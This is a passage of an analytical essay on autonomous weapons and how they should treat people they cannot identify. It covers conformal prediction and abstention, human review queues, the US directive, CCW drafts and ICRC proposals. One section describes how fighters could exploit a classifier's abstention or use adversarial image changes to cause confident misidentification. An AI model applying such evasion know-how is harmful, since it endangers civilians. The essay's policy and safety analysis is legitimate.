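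One fix is to add a category for "anything else" and train it with examples, but the classifier can still fail on things unlike those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A weapon designer would have to collect such examples for people on a battlefield without knowing which unexpected cases will arise.

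Larger models trained on more data did better, but the largest one tested still made some errors. The argument shows that a confident score is poor evidence that an input belongs to any known category. It doesn't prove that detection always fails, and inputs very different from the training data are often easy to detect.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one category, it produces a set of categories that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 99% of the time. A simple version works like this:

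1. Engineers set aside labelled examples that they did not use for training.
2. They calculate how strange each example looks for its category.
3. For a new input, the method tries each possible category and calculates how strange the input would be if it belonged there.
4. It excludes a category if no more than 1% of the examples, counting the new input itself, look at least as strange.

The guarantee holds for almost any classifier, though a poor one will produce less useful sets. With two categories, "fighter" and "civilian", a set can contain either one, both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues accept only sets with a single category and treat the others as abstentions.

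| Prediction set | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fighter only | The input looks typical enough of fighters but not of civilians |
| Civilian only | The input looks typical enough of civilians but not of fighters |
| Both | Ambiguity: either category is plausible |
| Neither | Novelty: the input looks too strange for both |

The 99% guarantee covers all the sets together, not just the ones a user acts on. A set containing both categories can't be wrong, so all the mistakes are in the other sets. Suppose a classifier assigns sets to 10,000 people, 8,000 with both categories and 2,000 with one. About 100 sets will be wrong, all among the 2,000, which makes their error rate about 5%. To calculate this rate in general, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues subtract the share of empty sets from the overall error rate, then divide by the share of sets with one category.

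Even that 5% is an average over people labelled "fighter" and people labelled "civilian". *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee across all categories from one that holds for each category separately. The second is stronger, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare fighters. With 9,800 civilians, a 99% guarantee for civilians still allows 98 of them to receive sets that exclude "civilian". If all 98 were labelled "fighter only", they would make up about a third of the people with that label, even if the system labelled all 200 fighters correctly.

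The guarantee can hold on aerial images. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared three versions of the method, and all three reached the 90% target in the median trial. A higher target produced larger sets, so a system that acts only on single categories would abstain more often. In one experiment on chemical data, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that the method abstained on at least 60% of cases at every setting.

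The guarantee also requires the examples and the new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. This is roughly true if both are random samples from the same population. It isn't true if the examples come from a training ground and the new inputs from a village, or if the herders have left for the season. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that some variants aim to keep the guarantee when the data shift or someone tampers with the inputs. These variants generally have to assume a limit on the size of the change.

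### Opponents who choose what the sensor sees

An enemy can change its appearance on purpose, which breaks exchangeability. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee against arbitrary changes requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or abstaining on some inputs. A classifier that can abstain may therefore keep its error rate low even on inputs that an opponent has chosen, but it may have to abstain on nearly all of them.

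Such theories usually assume that the correct label for a given appearance stays the same. A fighter who dresses as a farmer and carries a hoe breaks that assumption. The image is familiar, and the classifier can correctly recognise everything visible in it. Abstention can't help if nothing in the sensor data distinguishes the fighter from a farmer.

Fighters can also exploit abstention. If a weapon holds fire when its classifier abstains, a fighter can stop it from firing by looking strange enough for the software to reject the image, without having to pass for a civilian. If commanders responded by making the weapon abstain less, they would endanger people who look unfamiliar for innocent reasons, such as someone using a homemade walking frame.

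An enemy who wanted the weapon to kill civilians would instead need its classifier to misidentify them with high confidence. Researchers have shown since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can cause such mistakes, so a high confidence threshold is no defence.

### When the software refers 500 cases a day

If the weapon refers a case to a human whenever it abstains, the caseload can quickly become unmanageable. Suppose the system abstains on 5% of the 10,000 people it scans in a day. At two minutes each, the 500 cases would take almost 17 hours to review, and one operator could get through only 240 in an eight-hour shift.

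*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem for AI systems that refer cases to experts. Referred cases join a queue, so the penalty for another referral depends on how many are already waiting. The earlier calculation set the penalty for asking at half the penalty for missing a fighter, which might be reasonable if the operator has nothing else to do. With a long queue, the person may have left or reached the post before anyone looks. Once the penalty for asking exceeds 0.99 times the penalty for missing a fighter, a weapon following the formula would never ask, and its threshold for attacking would fall from 0.995 back to 0.99, so it would attack on weaker evidence because its operator was busy.

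Tired reviewers also make more mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. The paper models reviewers as improving with practice and then declining with fatigue, and its method accounts for their workload before sending them more cases.

Reviewers can also pick up bad habits from the cases they are sent. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) imagines an airport screener who receives only scans of pointed objects that turn out to be harmless. The screener learns to clear them quickly and then clears a dangerous one. With a weapon, the opposite habit is more dangerous. If nearly everyone the software refers turns out to be a fighter, the operator may start approving attacks without looking closely, and may then approve one on a shepherd.

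Designers can limit the load by ranking the questions. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a rescue system in which one operator supervises several drones. When a drone is highly confident that it has found a victim, it alerts the operator and waits. When it is less confident, it sends an alert with a time limit and keeps scanning, then dismisses the detection if its confidence doesn't rise.

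Dismissing a detection could leave an earthquake victim under the rubble, but a weapon that dismissed an uncertain target would spare someone. A time limit on the operator's answer is therefore much safer for a weapon if no answer means "hold fire". The weapon should also hold fire when the operator looks and still can't tell. The software refers the cases that are hardest for it to classify, and a blurred figure at dusk may be just as unclear to a person looking at the same picture.

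## What governments require: the US directive and the Geneva text

A weapon can hold fire when neither its software nor its operator can identify a person with confidence, but somebody has to require it to. The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. In Geneva, experts from the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been drafting elements of an international instrument. Both texts focus much more on where, when and for how long a weapon may attack than on what it should do about someone it can't identify.

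### Stop, or ask the operator

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing.

The original version, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, mentioned only a time limit and required the weapon to "seek" human input. Read literally, that would let a weapon request input, receive none and continue. The new text closes this gap by requiring the weapon to "obtain" input. Scharre (2023) notes in a commentary that the new text also added the limit on area and left room for other constraints. But the original required testing to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, while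 the new text requires only "sufficient confidence". This requirement is weaker but more realistic, since no test can rule out every failure. The clause doesn't specify how much confidence is enough.

The directive's general policy section has no separate rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operator. A weapon that has exceeded its limits must then stop, because it can't obtain the operator's input. But one that is still within its limits could go on attacking, since autonomous weapons by definition need no further input.

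The stop-or-ask rule also doesn't mention identification. Suppose a commander sets a weapon to guard two square kilometres of forest for 12 hours, and it shoots a villager after ten minutes. The directive aims to make such unintended engagements unlikely, but the weapon stayed within its time and area, so the rule would have stopped it only if the commander had also made confident identification one of its limits.

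The directive relies on senior review to catch such problems. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. A weapon designed to shoot people on a trail would need both approvals, but the directive doesn't forbid it.

Some weapons that attack only "materiel targets", meaning objects, are exempt from this review. They include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles. But an object can have people inside, as the two aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003 did. A supervised missile battery that protects a base from sudden air attack could still qualify for the exemption.

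### A revision that is overdue

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

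A policy revision could change default actions without any change to the weapons. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For those weapons, officials can withdraw the instruction to ask a human.

CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets, as well as the drone that attacks them. This would help people who fail identification, because the decisive mistake may happen on a server far from the drone.

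A Senate panel has approved a bill that would require ways to intervene in or end an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic used to select targets, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Manual control helps only while someone can reach the weapon. The records would help investigators, who couldn't find the unit's duty log in the Calipari case.

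### What the Geneva drafts contain

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons works from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises between rounds of talks. The December 2025 version would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also lists measures that states "should" take to keep autonomous weapons under human judgement and control.

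| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it could do for someone the weapon can't identify |
|---|---|
| A human assesses legal obligations | Depends on whether the human does so before or after the person appears |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Makes the encounter less likely, and limits the harm if the weapon keeps making the same mistake |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Stops the weapon from loosening its own criteria |
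| Timely deactivation, or self-destruction or self-deactivation | Lets an operator stop the weapon, if it has that feature and the operator notices in time |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Means that a person on foot should not be a target at all |

The limit on the number of attacks is useful even if a weapon fires on everyone it meets, because a weapon allowed only three attacks would have to stop after the third. The deactivation measure is weaker because the draft joins its options with "and/or", so a weapon that nobody could switch off would comply if it eventually destroyed itself.

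The Geneva draft has no clause on doubt about whether a person is a civilian. It requires users to obey existing humanitarian law, so states that have joined Additional Protocol I would still have to presume that such a person is a civilian, but it doesn't extend that rule to other states.

The group also disagrees about what it means to identify a target. In September 2025 it considered defining identification as scanning an area and matching a person or object against a target profile set in advance, but the December draft dropped the definition. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, finds five meanings in use, ranging from detecting something to classifying it as a lawful target. A weapon set to find people with rifles would correctly identify a shepherd carrying one if identification means matching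 a profile, but not if it means classifying him as a lawful target.

The text changed again in 2026. In the March session, every delegation supported changing "may" to "must" in the statement that autonomous weapons may be used only in accordance with humanitarian law. According to Sari, the June version requires an appropriate level of human judgement and control, but not constant direct control. Under that version, a weapon also no longer counts as autonomous if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target or group of targets.

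The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft report that the group took into its final session. The draft required developers to test weapons in realistic and variable conditions and to make their identification functions adequately predictable and reliable. To comply, testers would have to try an image classifier under cloud and at dusk.

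The Geneva draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects, which the ICRC wanted restored. The ICRC's list of critical additions did not include a clause on doubt. Italy's delegation said the parties agreed at the September session on the basic elements of a definition.

A doubt clause could be short. For example, it could forbid a weapon from attacking unless it has established that the person or object is a lawful target. Governments would have to argue about what "established" means, as they have about "doubt" in Additional Protocol I, but even a vague clause would make holding fire the default.

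### A mandate without a legal form

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a Review Conference that could have opened negotiations on a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked those negotiations, according to Jurist, a legal news site. Instead, the parties gave the expert group a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will not decide whether it is binding until the group has drafted it.

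Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group now has a mandate to produce an instrument, but states that oppose binding rules can still insist on a voluntary one. Unless states agree on something elsewhere first, a weapon's default action will depend on existing law and each government's policy until at least 2028.

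### When the duty to verify falls due

Existing law already requires attackers to check their targets. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian or something else the law protects. Sari divides this duty into four tasks:

1. Gather information about the possible target and its surroundings.
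2. Assess how reliable the information is.
3. Decide whether the target is one the law allows them to attack.
4. Confirm that the person or object they are about to hit is the one they assessed.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so an attacker must make the effort but need not be right every time. Countries differ on how sure an attacker must be. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief, and Norway requires only that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. Software that applied the Norwegian standard literally could fire at a target with a 51% probability of being lawful. Even if its probabilities were accurate, about half of its attacks at that level would hit a person or object it should have spared.

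For an autonomous weapon, the main dispute is about when people must complete these tasks. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon. It reasons that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful, and since they do not intervene after activation, they must decide beforehand. They must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Few commanders could honestly conclude that about a forest trail that villagers use.

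Sari thinks the duty lasts longer than this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers must verify the particular person or object they attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't show whether the thing on the road is a launcher or a lorry.
2. An autonomous weapon selects its particular target after activation.
3. At activation, therefore, there is no particular target to verify, and nobody can complete the duty.
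4. If only humans could carry out the legal parts of verification, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful.
5. Neither the ICRC nor most states accept that conclusion.
6. The law must therefore allow a machine to carry out part of the duty, if it can do so well enough.

The third step does not hold in every setting. Suppose a commander knows that the only vessels in a closed stretch of water that fit a mine's target profile are enemy submarines. The commander has not picked out a particular submarine, but has good grounds for believing that whichever one triggers the mine will be a lawful target. The ICRC's approach can work in such places, which is why the ICRC wants strict limits on where people use autonomous weapons. But where strangers can turn up, Sari is right that something has to check the target at the time of the strike.

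The ICRC agrees that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. It therefore wants a human to monitor the weapon and be able to switch it off. The practical disagreement is about whether software may do the final check when no human can.

### Two weapons that already have defaults

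Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how people and machines might share the work of verification. The Harpy flies to a chosen area and circles until it detects a radar signal. It compares the signal with a library of enemy air-defence radars and dives at the radar if it finds a match. According to its manufacturer, it automatically aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact.

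The Harpy therefore stops attacking when it loses the signal that identified its target. An enemy can exploit this by switching off the radar, but the radar then can't guide missiles, so the Harpy's owner still gets much of what it wanted. Holding fire usually gives the enemy more of an advantage, because a fighter who hides a rifle to avoid being attacked can pick the rifle up again a moment later.

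The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that compares images from its camera with learned features of a type of target. An operator normally assigns each bomb a target. The manufacturer says that if the bomb can't find its target, the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether it may attack another. Two air forces could therefore buy the same bomb and give it opposite defaults, and a legal review of the hardware alone would not reveal the difference.

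Sari also argues that a machine can apply the presumption of civilian status by withholding fire whenever its confidence is below a set level. The remaining question is whether a reasonable commander would accept that level. Schmitt and Thurnher's proposal for programmed doubt relies on much the same idea.

This works only if the confidence score is accurate. Sari's test would rule out a weapon whose scores were badly wrong, since no reasonable commander would accept one. But the commander would have to know how accurate the scores are in the place where the weapon will operate.

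The duty to do everything feasible can also require a human to verify the target. Sari thinks that if people could do this more reliably than the machine, the law requires their involvement, other things being equal, unless the delay would lose so much military advantage that the loss clearly outweighed the added protection. The ICRC is stricter about speed. If an autonomous weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene, and a slower weapon would be feasible and would reduce harm to civilians, the attacker may have to use the slower one. The ICRC's approach is better because it prevents a force from buying a very fast weapon and then citing its speed as a reason not to check.

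### Who has to distinguish

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that the principle of distinction binds the people who attack. In his view, the common argument that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they can't distinguish civilians from combatants misreads the principle. A bomb can't distinguish them either, but that doesn't make every bomb unlawful, because whoever drops it can choose a place where only soldiers are.

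The reply rebuts the claim that a weapon must recognise civilians wherever anyone uses it, because a torpedo doesn't endanger farmers even if it can't recognise them. The reply also fits the ICRC's view that the duties of attackers belong to people, though the ICRC draws much stricter conclusions from that view.

The reply is less helpful for a weapon that searches for its own targets among a mixed population. A pilot who bombs a barracks has made the distinction by choosing that target, but a commander who sends a weapon to search a valley for people with rifles has left part of the distinction to the weapon. Either the weapon must be able to tell fighters from civilians, or the commander must first confirm that only fighters carry rifles there. If neither is possible, the commander has failed to distinguish.

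### Taking people off the target list

The ICRC's proposals would avoid most of these difficulties. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit all others to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The wording for the ban in its August paper covers any weapon that is triggered "by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that has a target profile representing people.

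Both limits exist because a target's legal status should be unlikely to change between activation and attack. A warship generally remains a military objective, but a bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target only until it goes back to carrying commuters. A person's status can change within seconds and may depend on motive. In the ICRC's example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base, soldiers may attack during the theft if the thief wants to help the enemy. If the motive is personal gain, the thief remains protected, even though a camera would record the same thing in both cases.

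Under the ban, an autonomous weapon would need no default for people on foot, because they would never be targets. The walker on the trail could ignore every warning, and the soldier with shattered legs could keep his rifle, without being attacked. The weapon would not have to recognise a raised hand or determine whether a villager was deaf. This protection is much more dependable than a confidence threshold, because it doesn't require anyone to set a threshold correctly.

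The ICRC also fears that police would use anti-personnel autonomous weapons, though human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups would acquire them. It cites as precedents the mine ban, which left anti-vehicle mines legal, and the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used the lasers in battle. The laser ban succeeded partly because no army relied on them yet.

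### What the opponents object to

In November, the United States and Russia objected to negotiating a binding treaty, not specifically to the ICRC's two limits. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests, Jurist reports.

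The ICRC agrees that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. But that law contains no presumption in favour of a soldier who may be surrendering, and states disagree about how much doubt is needed before a person must be treated as a civilian.

Other objections concern the wording. Some delegations worried that the definition would include homing missiles that forces can already use lawfully. According to Sari, several thought "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was too vague and didn't reflect an existing legal rule. Sari largely agrees that the phrase is too vague, and wants states to specify which tasks they may give to a machine and under what conditions.

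There is also a military case against the ICRC's limits. If 50 soldiers attacked a remote post on foot, an autonomous gun there would not be allowed to fire on them. A remotely operated gun could fire, but only while its link worked, and an enemy would try to jam the link. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature would also give fighters a reason to travel in ordinary pickup trucks.

These drawbacks are real but limited. Fighters already have good reasons to use civilian trucks, and human soldiers could still attack a truck they had identified as a lawful target. The ban would matter most to a force that expects to lose contact with its weapons and has few troops to spare. That force has a serious argument for letting a weapon fire at people without human control, but the loss of contact would also mean that no human could decide what to do when the weapon detected someone it could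 not identify.

### People inside and beside the target

A weapon that attacks only objects will still kill people. The soldiers inside an enemy tank are usually lawful targets, but the crew may have surrendered, or the tank may be carrying prisoners. The ICRC's ban wouldn't cover this case, because the target profile represents a tank, not the people in it. A tank crew can signal surrender fairly visibly, but the weapon will respond only if its designers have built it to.

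The limits also don't protect friendly forces. A friendly F-15 is also a military aircraft, so a weapon restricted to military aircraft still needs IFF or some other way to tell friend from enemy, and a default for when that fails. An airliner is better protected in theory, since it isn't a military objective by nature, but the crew of the Vincennes shot one down believing it was an F-14 fighter.

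The ICRC's further proposal, to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, would offer more protection. It would rule out fully automatic air defence beneath a busy airway like the one over the Gulf in 1988. It would also help the driver of the unmarked farm truck. The ICRC already considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it. But commanders most want automatic defences when missiles are coming at a ship or a city, and civilians are often nearby in those situations.

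If civilians may be inside or beside a target, the law requires a judgement about proportionality. Attackers must not launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sari argues that nobody can make this judgement until the weapon has found its target, because the likely harm depends on where the target is and who is around it. That leaves three options:

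- The weapon sends what it sees to a human, who makes the judgement. This takes time and needs a link.
- The weapon makes the judgement itself. Sari acknowledges near-universal agreement that current AI can't do this.
- The weapon breaks off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This asks less of the software but makes the weapon much less useful, since an enemy could park a tank beside a house.

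The last option amounts to holding fire by default, which is the safest of the three when no human is available. But it protects only the bystanders the weapon detects, and at dusk it may detect none, as with the rescue drones. So the weapon should also hold fire when the light is too poor for it to detect people.
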